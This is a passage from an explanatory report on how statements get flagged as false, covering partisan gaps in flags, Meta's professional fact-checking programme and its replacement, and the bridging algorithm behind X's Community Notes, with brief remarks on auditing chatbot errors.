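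A random sample of each side's statements, including the unflagged ones, would help. Judges who don't know who made each statement would decide which are false. With 1,000 statements from each side, they would find about 100 and 50 falsehoods in the first case and about 75 from each side in the second. Chance would seldom move any of these counts by more than 20, so the sample would distinguish the two cases. The annotator's catch rates could then be calculated by division.

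The judges may also be biased, so it helps to draw them from both camps and to begin with claims that have an official answer, like the ballot deadline in Statement A. Real annotators also wrongly flag statements, so the judges should examine a sample of the flagged ones too.

### Republicans, Democrats and unequal flags

Two much-cited studies try to separate the explanations using data on Americans' posts. Mosleh and four colleagues published the first in *Nature*, and Mosleh (2024) summarises it in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted in October 2020 about the US presidential election. Half had used a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

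The researchers then needed a measure of misinformation that didn't depend on Twitter's decisions. They recorded which of 60 news sites each person had linked to before the election, and asked eight professional fact-checkers how trustworthy those sites were. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that this panel had 970 members, balanced between the parties. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters still shared far more such links when only the Republicans' ratings counted.

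That is good evidence against the idea that liberal raters created the difference, but weaker evidence about Twitter's conduct. The ratings apply to whole sites, but an unreliable site can publish a true story, and some people may distrust a site only because they've never heard of it. The study also doesn't establish why Twitter suspended each account, and Mosleh accepts that it can't rule out bias by the platform. Mosleh's main conclusion, which Iyer (2024) quotes in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, is only that even politically neutral policies should be expected to produce unequal enforcement.

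The second study covers annotations instead of suspensions. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language Community Notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Republicans' posts received 60% of the proposed notes. Raters found 10.4% of those notes helpful, compared with 6.8% of the notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans had written 70% of the posts with notes rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where the Republican share was 82%.

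Democrats had written more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", so the larger number of notes proposed on Republican posts is not simply a result of there being more Republicans. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) counts 18,251 Republican accounts and 20,889 Democratic ones in a dataset of the same size. That is about seven proposed notes per Republican account and four per Democratic account, so the imbalance comes from how often contributors wrote notes on the same accounts. Much of it may come from a few very prominent accounts.

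Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. Renault and colleagues also considered whether Democrats might dominate the pool of contributors and so propose more notes on Republicans' posts. In that case, X's bridging algorithm should have reduced the imbalance, because it requires support from both sides.

This is a strong argument against biased verdicts, but it doesn't show how many falsehoods contributors missed on each side. If nobody writes a note on a Democrat's false post, or the only note is too poor to win approval, the falsehood isn't counted. Suppose contributors who dislike Democrats wrote many careless notes, while those who dislike Republicans picked clear errors and cited good sources. The Republican share would then rise at the rating stage even if both parties posted falsehoods equally often. Nothing in the data shows that this happened,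 but Renault and colleagues can't exclude it because their random sample of posts doesn't include a verdict on whether each one is true.

Deleted posts cause another problem, because researchers can't tell who wrote them. In their own American data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found helpful notes on 8.3% of left-leaning users' annotated posts and 12.9% of right-leaning users'. They then used the pattern of ratings on each note to guess which side had written the deleted posts. Users on the left appeared to delete 45% of their posts after a helpful note, compared with 36% on the right. Correcting for this would raise the rates to about 12% and 16%, narrowing the gap. It could narrow further if politically active users on the left delete more than estimated.

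The data on election rumours from 2022 come closest to providing actual catch rates. Fact-checkers covered 59 of the 113 right-leaning rumours (52%) but only four of the 19 left-leaning ones (21%). Checked rumours from the right outnumbered those from the left by almost 15 to one, mostly because the right had six times as many rumours, but also because its catch rate was two and a half times as high. Each side's explanation is partly right here, although 19 rumours is a small sample and the list depended on what the observers noticed.

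When Wack and colleagues accounted for the type of claim and other features, they found little evidence that party itself affected coverage. Fact-checkers who prefer easily checked claims will, even without intending to, flag one side more often if that side makes more such claims.

Together, these studies make it likely that Republicans on Twitter and X shared more misinformation than Democrats did in the periods covered. The agreement of Republican raters is particularly hard to dismiss. It is still unknown how much of the gap in flags comes from selection. The finding concerns people who posted on social media at particular times, so it can't be used to predict which way a chatbot's errors will lean.

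### When the statement is a private answer

All of this research starts with posts that other people could see, but most chatbot answers are private, so outsiders cannot sample them. This weakens user requests more than the other methods above. A voter who receives Statement A has no reason to doubt or report it, while a user who dislikes Statement B might report it at once. Reports will therefore over-represent answers that annoy people and miss the errors that people believe. Some answers become public as screenshots, but people tend to share the outrageous ones, and a screenshot can leave out the instructions that produced the answer.

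Answers also differ between users. A language model's output is normally partly random, and it also depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, anything the product has stored about the user, and the web pages it retrieves. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong ballot deadline once in every 50 answers. A checker who asks once has a 98% chance of getting the right date, and one who asks 100 times still has a 13% chance of never seeing the error. If 100,000 voters ask, about 2,000 will get the wrong date. By the time somebody complains, the developer may have changed the model, and the checker may be unable to reproduce the answer.

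Checkers can write a single note on a recurring claim and reuse it on each answer that repeats the claim, as the CrossNote prototype does for posts. Choosing what to check then means choosing which claims to list. Software has to read each answer to find matches, and sending every answer to an outside checker would expose private conversations. Instead, the developer could run the matching itself, or the reader's device could do it with a downloaded list of claims.

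The alternative is to annotate a sample. The study of chatbots before the 2026 midterms used test questions, which didn't require seeing any voter's conversation. Testers can use the resulting ratings to warn readers about a product, but not to tell a particular voter that today's answer is wrong. They also have to choose which questions to ask, rather than which posts to check. Every chatbot will look worse on a test full of obscure local deadlines than on one about national election dates, and outsiders don't know which questions voters ask.

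The developer usually holds the logs needed to calculate a chatbot's error rate, though a company that has built the chatbot into its own product may hold them instead, or as well. OpenAI could estimate how often ChatGPT's answers showed political bias because it could sample its own traffic. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that calculation without its cooperation. The company with the most to lose from a high error rate therefore controls the data.

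Comparisons between developers therefore have the same flaw as comparisons between parties. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, where contributors can write notes on what it says. A rival that answers only in private chats might make just as many errors and receive no notes, so note counts would favor developers whose answers are harder to see.

An outside auditor could correct for this by drawing a random sample of logged answers from each developer, judging them without knowing which system wrote them, and publishing only the rates. But people discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots, and removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking. Limiting the sample to questions about public matters such as election rules would expose less, but somebody would have to write the filter that selects those conversations. Users could also donate their chats, although volunteers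 may ask different questions from other users.

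## Verdicts by professional fact-checkers

After choosing a statement, an annotator has to decide whether it is wrong. Professional fact-checkers have done this in public for more than twenty years, mostly with politicians' speeches and ordinary people's posts. Since 2016 many have also done it for a technology company, so their experience is the closest precedent for outsiders a developer pays to check its AI.

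### From campaign coverage to a code of principles

American newspapers began checking campaign adverts in the early 1990s, but they usually stopped after the election. The first lasting political fact-checkers appeared in the next decade. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania founded FactCheck.org in 2003. In 2007 a Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times, launched PolitiFact, and The Washington Post started its Fact Checker column. PolitiFact graded claims in six steps from True to Pants on Fire, while the Post awarded up to four Pinocchios. Grades made verdicts easy to quote and count, but they forced reporters to give a half-right statement a single score. At PolitiFact, the reporter who researches a claim proposes a grade and three editors vote on it.

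The Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, set up the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) in 2015, and the network adopted a code of principles a year later. The IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) explains that members must disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and must document each check well enough for others to replicate it. The code also requires nonpartisanship. An outside assessor examines each applicant, and members must renew their status. Awkwardly, Poynter also owns PolitiFact, so the certifier and one of the organisations it certifies have the same parent.

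The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) counted 451 active fact-checking projects in 111 countries, up from 17 organisations fifteen years earlier. Much of that growth came to depend on funding from Meta.

### How Meta turns a verdict into a label

Facebook, as Meta was then called, started its fact-checking programme in December 2016, after criticism of the false news that had spread during that year's presidential election. The programme has ended in the United States but still operates elsewhere. To join, an organisation needs certification from the IFCN or, in Europe, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, and then signs a contract with Meta, which pays for the work. At the start of 2025 Meta had ten American partners, and the Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 participating projects worldwide.

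Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the procedure. Software looks for suspicious posts, using signals such as users' reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show these posts to fewer people before anyone has reviewed them. Fact-checkers choose from these posts or find their own. They research the claim, which may involve phoning sources or authenticating a video, then pick one of six ratings. Meta wrote the definitions of the ratings, but its *Content ratings fact-checkers use* says the company does not change the ratings that fact-checkers give.

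| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact | Adds a notice, cuts the post's reach sharply, bars it from ads |
| Altered | Edited or synthetic media that could mislead | The same as for False |
| Partly False | Some inaccuracies, or a mix of true and false claims | Adds a notice, cuts reach by less, bars it from ads |
| Missing Context | A false claim implied but not stated | Adds a notice, stops recommending the post, bars it from ads |
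| Satire or True | Irony that readers might take literally, or accurate content | Attaches the fact-checker's article without a warning |

Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered material face further penalties. Under the rules Meta (2024) published shortly before the American programme ended, all their posts ranked lower for 90 days, and pages and websites could no longer advertise or earn money.

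Suppose somebody posts Statement A, the wrong ballot deadline, on Facebook. Under Meta's definitions, a mistake about a date is Partly False if it could pass as an interpretation of something real, but an old government rule presented as current is False. Two careful fact-checkers could agree that the deadline is wrong and still choose different ratings, with different consequences for the person who posted it. Statement B, that immigration lowers native workers' wages, could be rated Partly False or Missing Context, or treated as an opinion that needs no rating.

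Meta also copies the notice to posts that are identical or almost identical. It generally leaves rewordings alone, because a small change of phrasing can make a false claim true. Such narrow matching makes sense for memes, which people share unchanged, but it would catch few chatbot answers, because their wording varies.

Anyone who disputes a rating has to persuade the fact-checker who gave it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that the company lifts its penalty if the fact-checker accepts a correction or changes the rating. In 2021 the fact-checker Lead Stories put a "missing context" label on an investigation of a vaccine trial published by the BMJ, a medical journal. The BMJ disputed the label, but according to *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022), Lead Stories stood by its rating and Facebook treated the matter as the fact-checker's responsibility.

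Meta exempted politicians from the programme. Clegg (2019), the company's head of global affairs, defended the rule in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*, saying that a private company should not referee political debate and that voters could judge politicians' claims for themselves. Facebook would still demote a politician's post if it shared material that fact-checkers had already debunked. In other cases, a voter who repeated a candidate's false claim might get a label even though the candidate would not. The exemption covered some of the speakers with the largest audiences and the most power to punish the company.

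Under a newer exemption in Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, fact-checkers may not rate an image or video as inauthentic if it already carries one of Meta's AI labels, though they may still rate a separate false claim in the post. The programme covers only public posts, so it excludes answers that Meta's own chatbot gives in private conversations.

### Whether fact-checkers agree

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers choose statements without a consistent rule, split one statement into several or merge several into one, and treat predictions and claims about causes as facts that anyone could look up. Political disputes are often about such claims, so in their view a fact-checker's verdict is frequently another political opinion.

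Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler had generalised from weak examples. She pointed out that when the leading American fact-checkers examined the same campaign claims, they mostly reached the same conclusion, which would be odd if their methods were arbitrary. Uscinski answered the same year that agreement might come from shared political bias as easily as from shared access to the truth.

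Uscinski is right that agreement alone does not establish accuracy. But Uscinski and Butler's original criticism applies to some statements far more than others. They thought fact-checkers could not settle claims about causes, such as Statement B, whereas Statement A is a claim about what a law says.

Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) directly measured agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. For those statements, agreement corrected for chance was 0.52, which is lower than social scientists usually accept when two people sort the same material. The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, which one or the other might call half true or mostly false.

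*Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem of scarce overlap by having three professional fact-checkers rate the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had selected for checking. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62. The fact-checkers were clearly responding to the same facts, but one fact-checker's rating was still an unreliable guide to another's.

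A much larger comparison was more favorable to fact-checkers. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Sian Lee and colleagues collected 22,349 articles by Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. The two organizations gave the same verdict on about seven in ten of these claims. After the researchers allowed for differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

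These results conflict less than they seem to. Lim counted a difference between neighbouring grades as a disagreement, but Lee and colleagues largely discounted such differences. Lim also looked at statements by politicians, who tend to choose words they can defend, while Snopes checks many hoaxes. One piece of evidence is enough to show that a photograph comes from another country or that a quotation is invented. With an ambiguous statement, the fact-checker must decide what the speaker meant, which part matters most and how much exaggeration to tolerate, and a small difference on any of these then leads to a different grade on the rating scale.

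Studies of overlap probably also overstate how often fact-checkers agree, since they include only claims that both outlets chose to check. Fact-checkers favour claims they can settle, as the election rumours of 2022 suggested. Agreement on a random sample of political statements, or of chatbot answers, would probably be lower.

### The charge of a liberal lean

Conservatives have long said that professional fact-checkers lean left. Their best-known figures come from Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota, who in 2011 counted a year of PolitiFact's verdicts. PolitiFact had checked similar numbers of statements from each party, but it gave its two lowest ratings to 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones. As with flags on X, the gap alone does not prove bias.

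Evidence about who does the fact-checking is harder to dismiss. In *The American Journalist Under Attack* (2022), Lars Willnat and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 American journalists, of whom 36% called themselves Democrats, 3.4% Republicans, and most of the rest independents. The survey did not single out fact-checkers, but fact-checking organisations recruit largely from newsrooms. A group with so few Republicans could share assumptions that none of its members would challenge, and they would still agree with each other.

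One withdrawn verdict shows how that might happen. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest grade, Pants on Fire, to a claim made on Fox News that the coronavirus was man-made and came from a laboratory. In May 2021 it removed the article from its database because, it said, scientists now disputed the assertion on which it had relied. It then described the claim as unsupported by evidence and in dispute, a much milder judgment than Pants on Fire. PolitiFact had treated the confidence of some experts as proof. A politically mixed team might have been more likely to notice that mistake, since many conservatives had taken the possibility of a laboratory origin seriously from the start.

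Fact-checkers answer that they submit to outside assessment, publish their sources and correct their errors. Nieman Lab quotes the European network's statement that its members meet the highest journalistic standards of non-biased reporting. The American programme also included two outlets on the right, The Dispatch and Check Your Fact, which belongs to the Daily Caller.

These replies only partly answer the charge. Published sources let a sceptic recheck any verdict, but they don't cover the statements that fact-checkers never selected. An assessor can confirm that an organisation follows its stated method, but a method applied consistently can still reflect the assumptions of the people using it. PolitiFact's corrections policy did work in the coronavirus case, but the correction took eight months.

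Allen and colleagues provide better evidence in the fact-checkers' defence. They also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans to rate the 207 articles, and the groups' average ratings matched those of the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. This agreement is hard to reconcile with a strong party slant in how fact-checkers judge such news stories.

The evidence supports the critics' claims about who works in fact-checking. If they also mean that fact-checkers' verdicts on plain falsehoods are partisan, the evidence for that is weak. The studies show least about how fact-checkers choose claims and grade ambiguous ones, which is where they have the most discretion. Researchers could test the grading by giving fact-checkers identical claims attributed to different parties.

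### The end of the American programme

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace American fact-checkers with community notes. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025), he said the fact-checkers had "been too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also said that moderation systems wrongly censoring only 1% of posts would affect millions of people.

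Zuckerberg's video offered no evidence for the charge of bias, and its point about censorship confused two systems. Meta's filters removed posts, whereas fact-checkers had no power to remove anything. Poynter's president, Neil Brown, replied that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that "Meta always held the cards" (Catalanello and Sanders, 2025, PolitiFact). His reply is fair about who made the rules, but it omits that a False rating greatly reduced a post's reach. Fact-checkers knew this when they gave the rating, so people whose posts lost reach had some reason to blame them.

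Meta may also have been responding to political pressure. Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta's announcement was a response to such threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." Trump's guess does not establish Meta's motive, and Zuckerberg's complaint about bias may well have been sincere. Either way, the company needed nobody else's consent. Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) records that new fact-check labels stopped in the United States on 7 April, three months after the announcement.

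Many fact-checkers depended heavily on Meta for revenue. The International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2024 found that 61.4% of responding organisations took part in Meta's programme. Its breakdown implies that about half of the participants who gave a figure got at least half their revenue from Meta. In the following year's survey, 37.7% of participants got at least half their revenue from Meta, and 21.2% got more than three quarters. The network puts Meta's average share of revenue at 45.5% in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the averages for all sources add up to well over 100% in both years.

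In 2025, 45.3% of organisations lost revenue and 38.3% cut staff. About three quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta was one cause. The others were the American government's closure of its foreign aid agency, USAID, that year and smaller payments from TikTok. The damage reached even countries where Meta's programme was still running. Francisco (2026), in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, reports that Meta's decision directly affected the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose main source of revenue was Meta.

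Few fact-checking organisations closed, but they covered fewer subjects on average. PolitiFact (2026) put the number of active fact-checkers at 437 in mid-2026, 27 below the 2024 peak. The share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and the share also fell for every other subject in the survey.

### The test in Latin America

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. During the test people can sign up as contributors, but only they can see the notes, and fact-checkers continue to work as before. Meta's *Community Notes* says that once the company is confident the product works, it will consider publishing notes in these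 countries and moving away from fact-checkers.

Meta supported the plan with American figures: 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 published notes, and over 200 million people who saw a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares these figures with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. The comparison is rough because the European total includes every copy that Meta's software matched to a verdict, so it reflects far fewer than 49 million separate fact-checks. Mündges attributes the gap mainly to this matching, and says that each copy of a post needs its own note. Meta's current rules do let contributors approve a note for near-identical posts, but the company hasn't said how many copies the 50,000 figure includes.

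A more useful test is whether notes appear on the posts that fact-checkers find false. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that AFP had checked. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta answered that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the American fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sets of figures can be right if volunteers are annotating different posts from the ones AFP checks.

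Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whom fact-checkers had never been allowed to rate, so the change to notes closed one of the old programme's worst gaps. But many notes weren't fact-checks, and often added opinions or context that readers didn't need.

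Fact-checkers object most to the choice of countries. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes the IFCN's warning about Nicaragua, which arbitrarily detains dissidents, and about well-documented disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador. The Oversight Board had also advised Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking abroad. Some of these critics are organisations whose income is at stake, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources. Meta could supply it by publishing its test results alongside those of the fact-checkers still working in the same countries. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep them.

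### Lessons for checkers paid by an AI developer

A developer that wanted outside checks on its chatbot might copy Meta's arrangement, under which fact-checkers reached their own verdicts and the company promised not to alter them. The promise covered only the verdicts, and Meta still decided which speakers were exempt, what each rating meant, what happened to a post afterwards and how long the programme would last. A developer could similarly respect every verdict on its chatbot's answers while withholding from the checkers any answers on the subjects where the chatbot does worst.

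The conflict of interest would also be greater. Meta paid fact-checkers to judge what its users wrote, and a False rating did the company little harm. Fact-checkers paid by a chatbot's developer would be judging that company's own product. If the company provides half their income, they have a reason to be lenient even if no one asks them to be. Paying them per verdict would add another distortion. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that payment tied to volume can encourage fact-checkers to pick easy claims.

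A safer contract would run for several years, with a long notice period and money from more than one developer. It would pay checkers to review a random sample of answers instead of paying for a number of verdicts, and give them the right to publish what they find. The studies of agreement also suggest limiting when checkers give verdicts. A checker can reasonably mark Statement A as wrong, but for Statement B, a note describing the range of estimates is more defensible than a grade. A second checker with different politics should read that note before it appears.

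Fact-checkers are in a poor position to demand such terms. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. But 62.8% let AI companies' software collect the articles on their websites, so developers can already use much of the profession's work without paying for it.

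## Verdicts by crowds: how bridging algorithms work and where they fail

If an ordinary vote among volunteers replaced fact-checkers, the camp with more volunteers would win every dispute, and complaints of bias would continue. Twitter faced this problem before Meta. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, recall that the first version, called Birdwatch, started in January 2021 with 500 contributors and accepted any note with at least 84% favourable ratings. Outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could exploit this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that Twitter's team designed, a bridging algorithm that favours notes with support from raters who usually disagree. Meta now uses a bridging algorithm too.

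### From proposal to display

To join Community Notes, a user needs an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no record of breaking X's rules. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, newcomers can only rate other people's notes at first. They can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes often enough.

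A contributor or an AI note writer then proposes a note on a post. Only other contributors can see the note at this stage. The algorithm records their ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. In the 2022 design, a note needed at least five ratings to get a verdict.

Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". If raters from different camps agree that it is helpful, it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" and everyone can see it. If they agree that it is not helpful, it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and stays hidden. If they don't agree, it keeps its starting status, even after thousands of ratings.

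X recalculates the scores as ratings arrive and locks a note's status after two weeks. Until then, a published note can disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happens more often on high-stakes topics, and more often to notes on posts by left-leaning authors than to notes on posts by right-leaning ones. This could be because a wider audience spotted weak notes, or because partisans arrived and voted good ones down.

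### How the score works

The algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u, which is positive for people who approve of most notes and negative for harsh raters.
- i_n is the score of note n, meaning how helpful raters find it beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
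- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Zero is the midpoint.

The product f_u · f_n is positive when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they have opposite signs, which lowers the rating.

The algorithm estimates all of these numbers together from the ratings alone, choosing the values that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. Raters who judge notes alike end up close together on the scale. On X, this scale corresponds roughly to left and right, although the algorithm uses no party labels.

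Film services use the same mathematics, matrix factorisation, to recommend films, with the last term helping them give people more of what they already like. Community Notes uses that term to discount approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and publishes a note if i_n, the part left over, reaches about 0.40. The note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so that strongly partisan notes stay hidden.

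A simplified example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is zero), and they form two camps, one at −0.5 and the other at +0.5.

Note 1 wins approval from 80% of each camp. The formula has to produce 0.8 for both:

0.8 = 0.3 + i_n − 0.5 f_n

0.8 = 0.3 + i_n + 0.5 f_n

Both equations hold only if f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5. That is above 0.40, so the note appears.

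Note 2 has 100 raters. All 90 in the camp at +0.5 approve of it, but only two of the ten at −0.5 do:

0.2 = 0.3 + i_n − 0.5 f_n

1.0 = 0.3 + i_n + 0.5 f_n

Adding the equations gives 1.2 = 0.6 + 2 i_n, so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.8. The note stays hidden although 92% of its raters liked it. Birdwatch's original rule, with its 84% threshold, would have reversed both results, showing this note and hiding the one at 80%.

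The camps' sizes make no difference here. Another 900 enthusiasts at +0.5 would leave Note 2's score at 0.3. In this example i_n is always the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.3, so a note needs an average of 70%. Its position f_n is the gap between the two rates, which must be under 50 points. Together, these conditions mean a note can't appear unless roughly 45% of the less friendly camp approves, however much the other camp likes it.

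The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values unless the ratings support them. It matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose everyone at +0.5 approves of Note 3 and nobody at −0.5 has seen it. The note may be excellent or may merely suit that camp, and the ratings fit both explanations. If the penalties on i_n and f_n were equal and served only to choose between such explanations, i_n would be 0.56 and the note would appear. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on i_n five times as large. The algorithm then attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, i_n falls to 0.31, and the note does not appear without ratings from the other camp.

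The percentages in the example are not X's actual cut-offs, because penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and μ is nearer 0.17 than 0.3 in X's data. Wojcik and colleagues also had the algorithm run twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched fewer than about two thirds of the provisional verdicts or had written too many poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters in 2022. X has since added more models and checks, but the formula remains at the core.

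### How few notes get through

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues report in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that 7.9% of these notes had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful", while the other 88.1% had never settled on either. Raters were not especially harsh, since 59.7% of their ratings were "helpful".

The low share of published notes doesn't prove that the system is failing, because many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, as Baxter and colleagues point out. Several notes often compete for the same post, and tens of thousands were written to argue that the post needs no note. Counting posts instead of notes corrects for some of this, but the share is not much higher. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* finds that over the first four years, 13.55% of posts with a proposed note got one rated helpful,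 after an average delay of 26 hours. The post with the most proposed notes was Donald Trump's mugshot of August 2023, captioned "Election Interference", which received 90 notes, none of them published.

The status "Needs More Ratings" covers two problems. Some notes have too few raters, which is common in smaller languages. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that 7.76% of notes in Greek reached publication, against 10.85% of all the notes they analysed. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortfall came from a lack of raters and X could fix it by recruiting more. Other notes have plenty of raters who disagree, and more ratings won't help those unless somebody changes their mind.

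### A vote count that raters could not settle

The clearest recent case of deadlock followed the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. The Associated Press's automated feed loaded one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative candidate, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and none for Pratt. Across the two updates he actually gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. McCullough (2026) checked the claim for PolitiFact in *Spencer Pratt didn’t receive zero votes in LA ballot drop* and found it false, as did the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles.

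*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, many with links to the county's results, and eight defended it. None of the 60 appeared. NoteTracker, a university dashboard that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all of them as having no consensus, so a lack of ratings was not the cause.

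DiResta concludes that when a political faction is motivated to believe a falsehood, its disagreement can effectively veto a basic fact-check. In the simplified example, a correction approved by 95% of one camp and 25% of the other would score 0.3, the same as Note 2. A better source would help only if it persuaded the second camp.

DiResta used the notes and their status histories, which show the deadlock but not how each rater voted. Some raters may have rejected a note because they thought another on the same post was better, but that is unlikely to explain why all 51 corrections failed. Partisan disagreement is the most likely cause.

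One rumour can't show how often this happens, but wider studies have found similar problems. During the 2024 American election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that users never saw a note on 74% of the misleading posts it examined for which somebody had written an accurate one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the algorithm's viewpoint scale with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries, and found that divisive posts around elections got too few notes. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) told Meta's Oversight Board that the features that make X's system credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

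The system's designers dispute that it avoids politics. In their interview they say that most notes people see concern controversial subjects such as elections, immigration and abortion. They add that opponents can often agree on something concrete, for instance that a video of a bombing is two years old. That is probably true of many notes, but the Los Angeles claim was just as concrete. Raters seem to agree on a fact when it does little harm to either side's case, but this one undermined a story about a stolen election.

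### Disagreement about whom to trust

X's formula gives each rater a single position, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. To test whether one is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings published up to June 2026, allowing each rater and note a second position. The second position improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, but a third added little.

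The first scale ran from the political left to the right. The second was largely independent of the first, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as public health agencies, major news outlets and official statistics. Two conservatives can agree about taxes, for example, but disagree about whether to believe a county's election returns.

Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale, trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. The result still fits the Los Angeles case, because a note that cites the county registrar gives people who think the registrar is corrupt no reason to change their minds.

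A second position in the formula would not by itself get such notes published, because their i_n stayed low in the refitted model too. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough when people who trust institutions and people who distrust them still disagree. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra scales may pick up differences in tone or humour, and the algorithm would then require agreement across divisions that have no political importance.

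### Whether agreement makes a note legitimate

The system's designers argue that many people do not want a technology or media company to decide what is misleading, so they learn little from its labels. The designers also argue that people with opposing views tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. If they can't agree, the note would probably persuade few readers and might make the whole system look biased, so X does better not to show it. X also publishes the code and the ratings so that outsiders can reproduce the results, and the designers said in 2024 that the company had never changed the status of an individual note.

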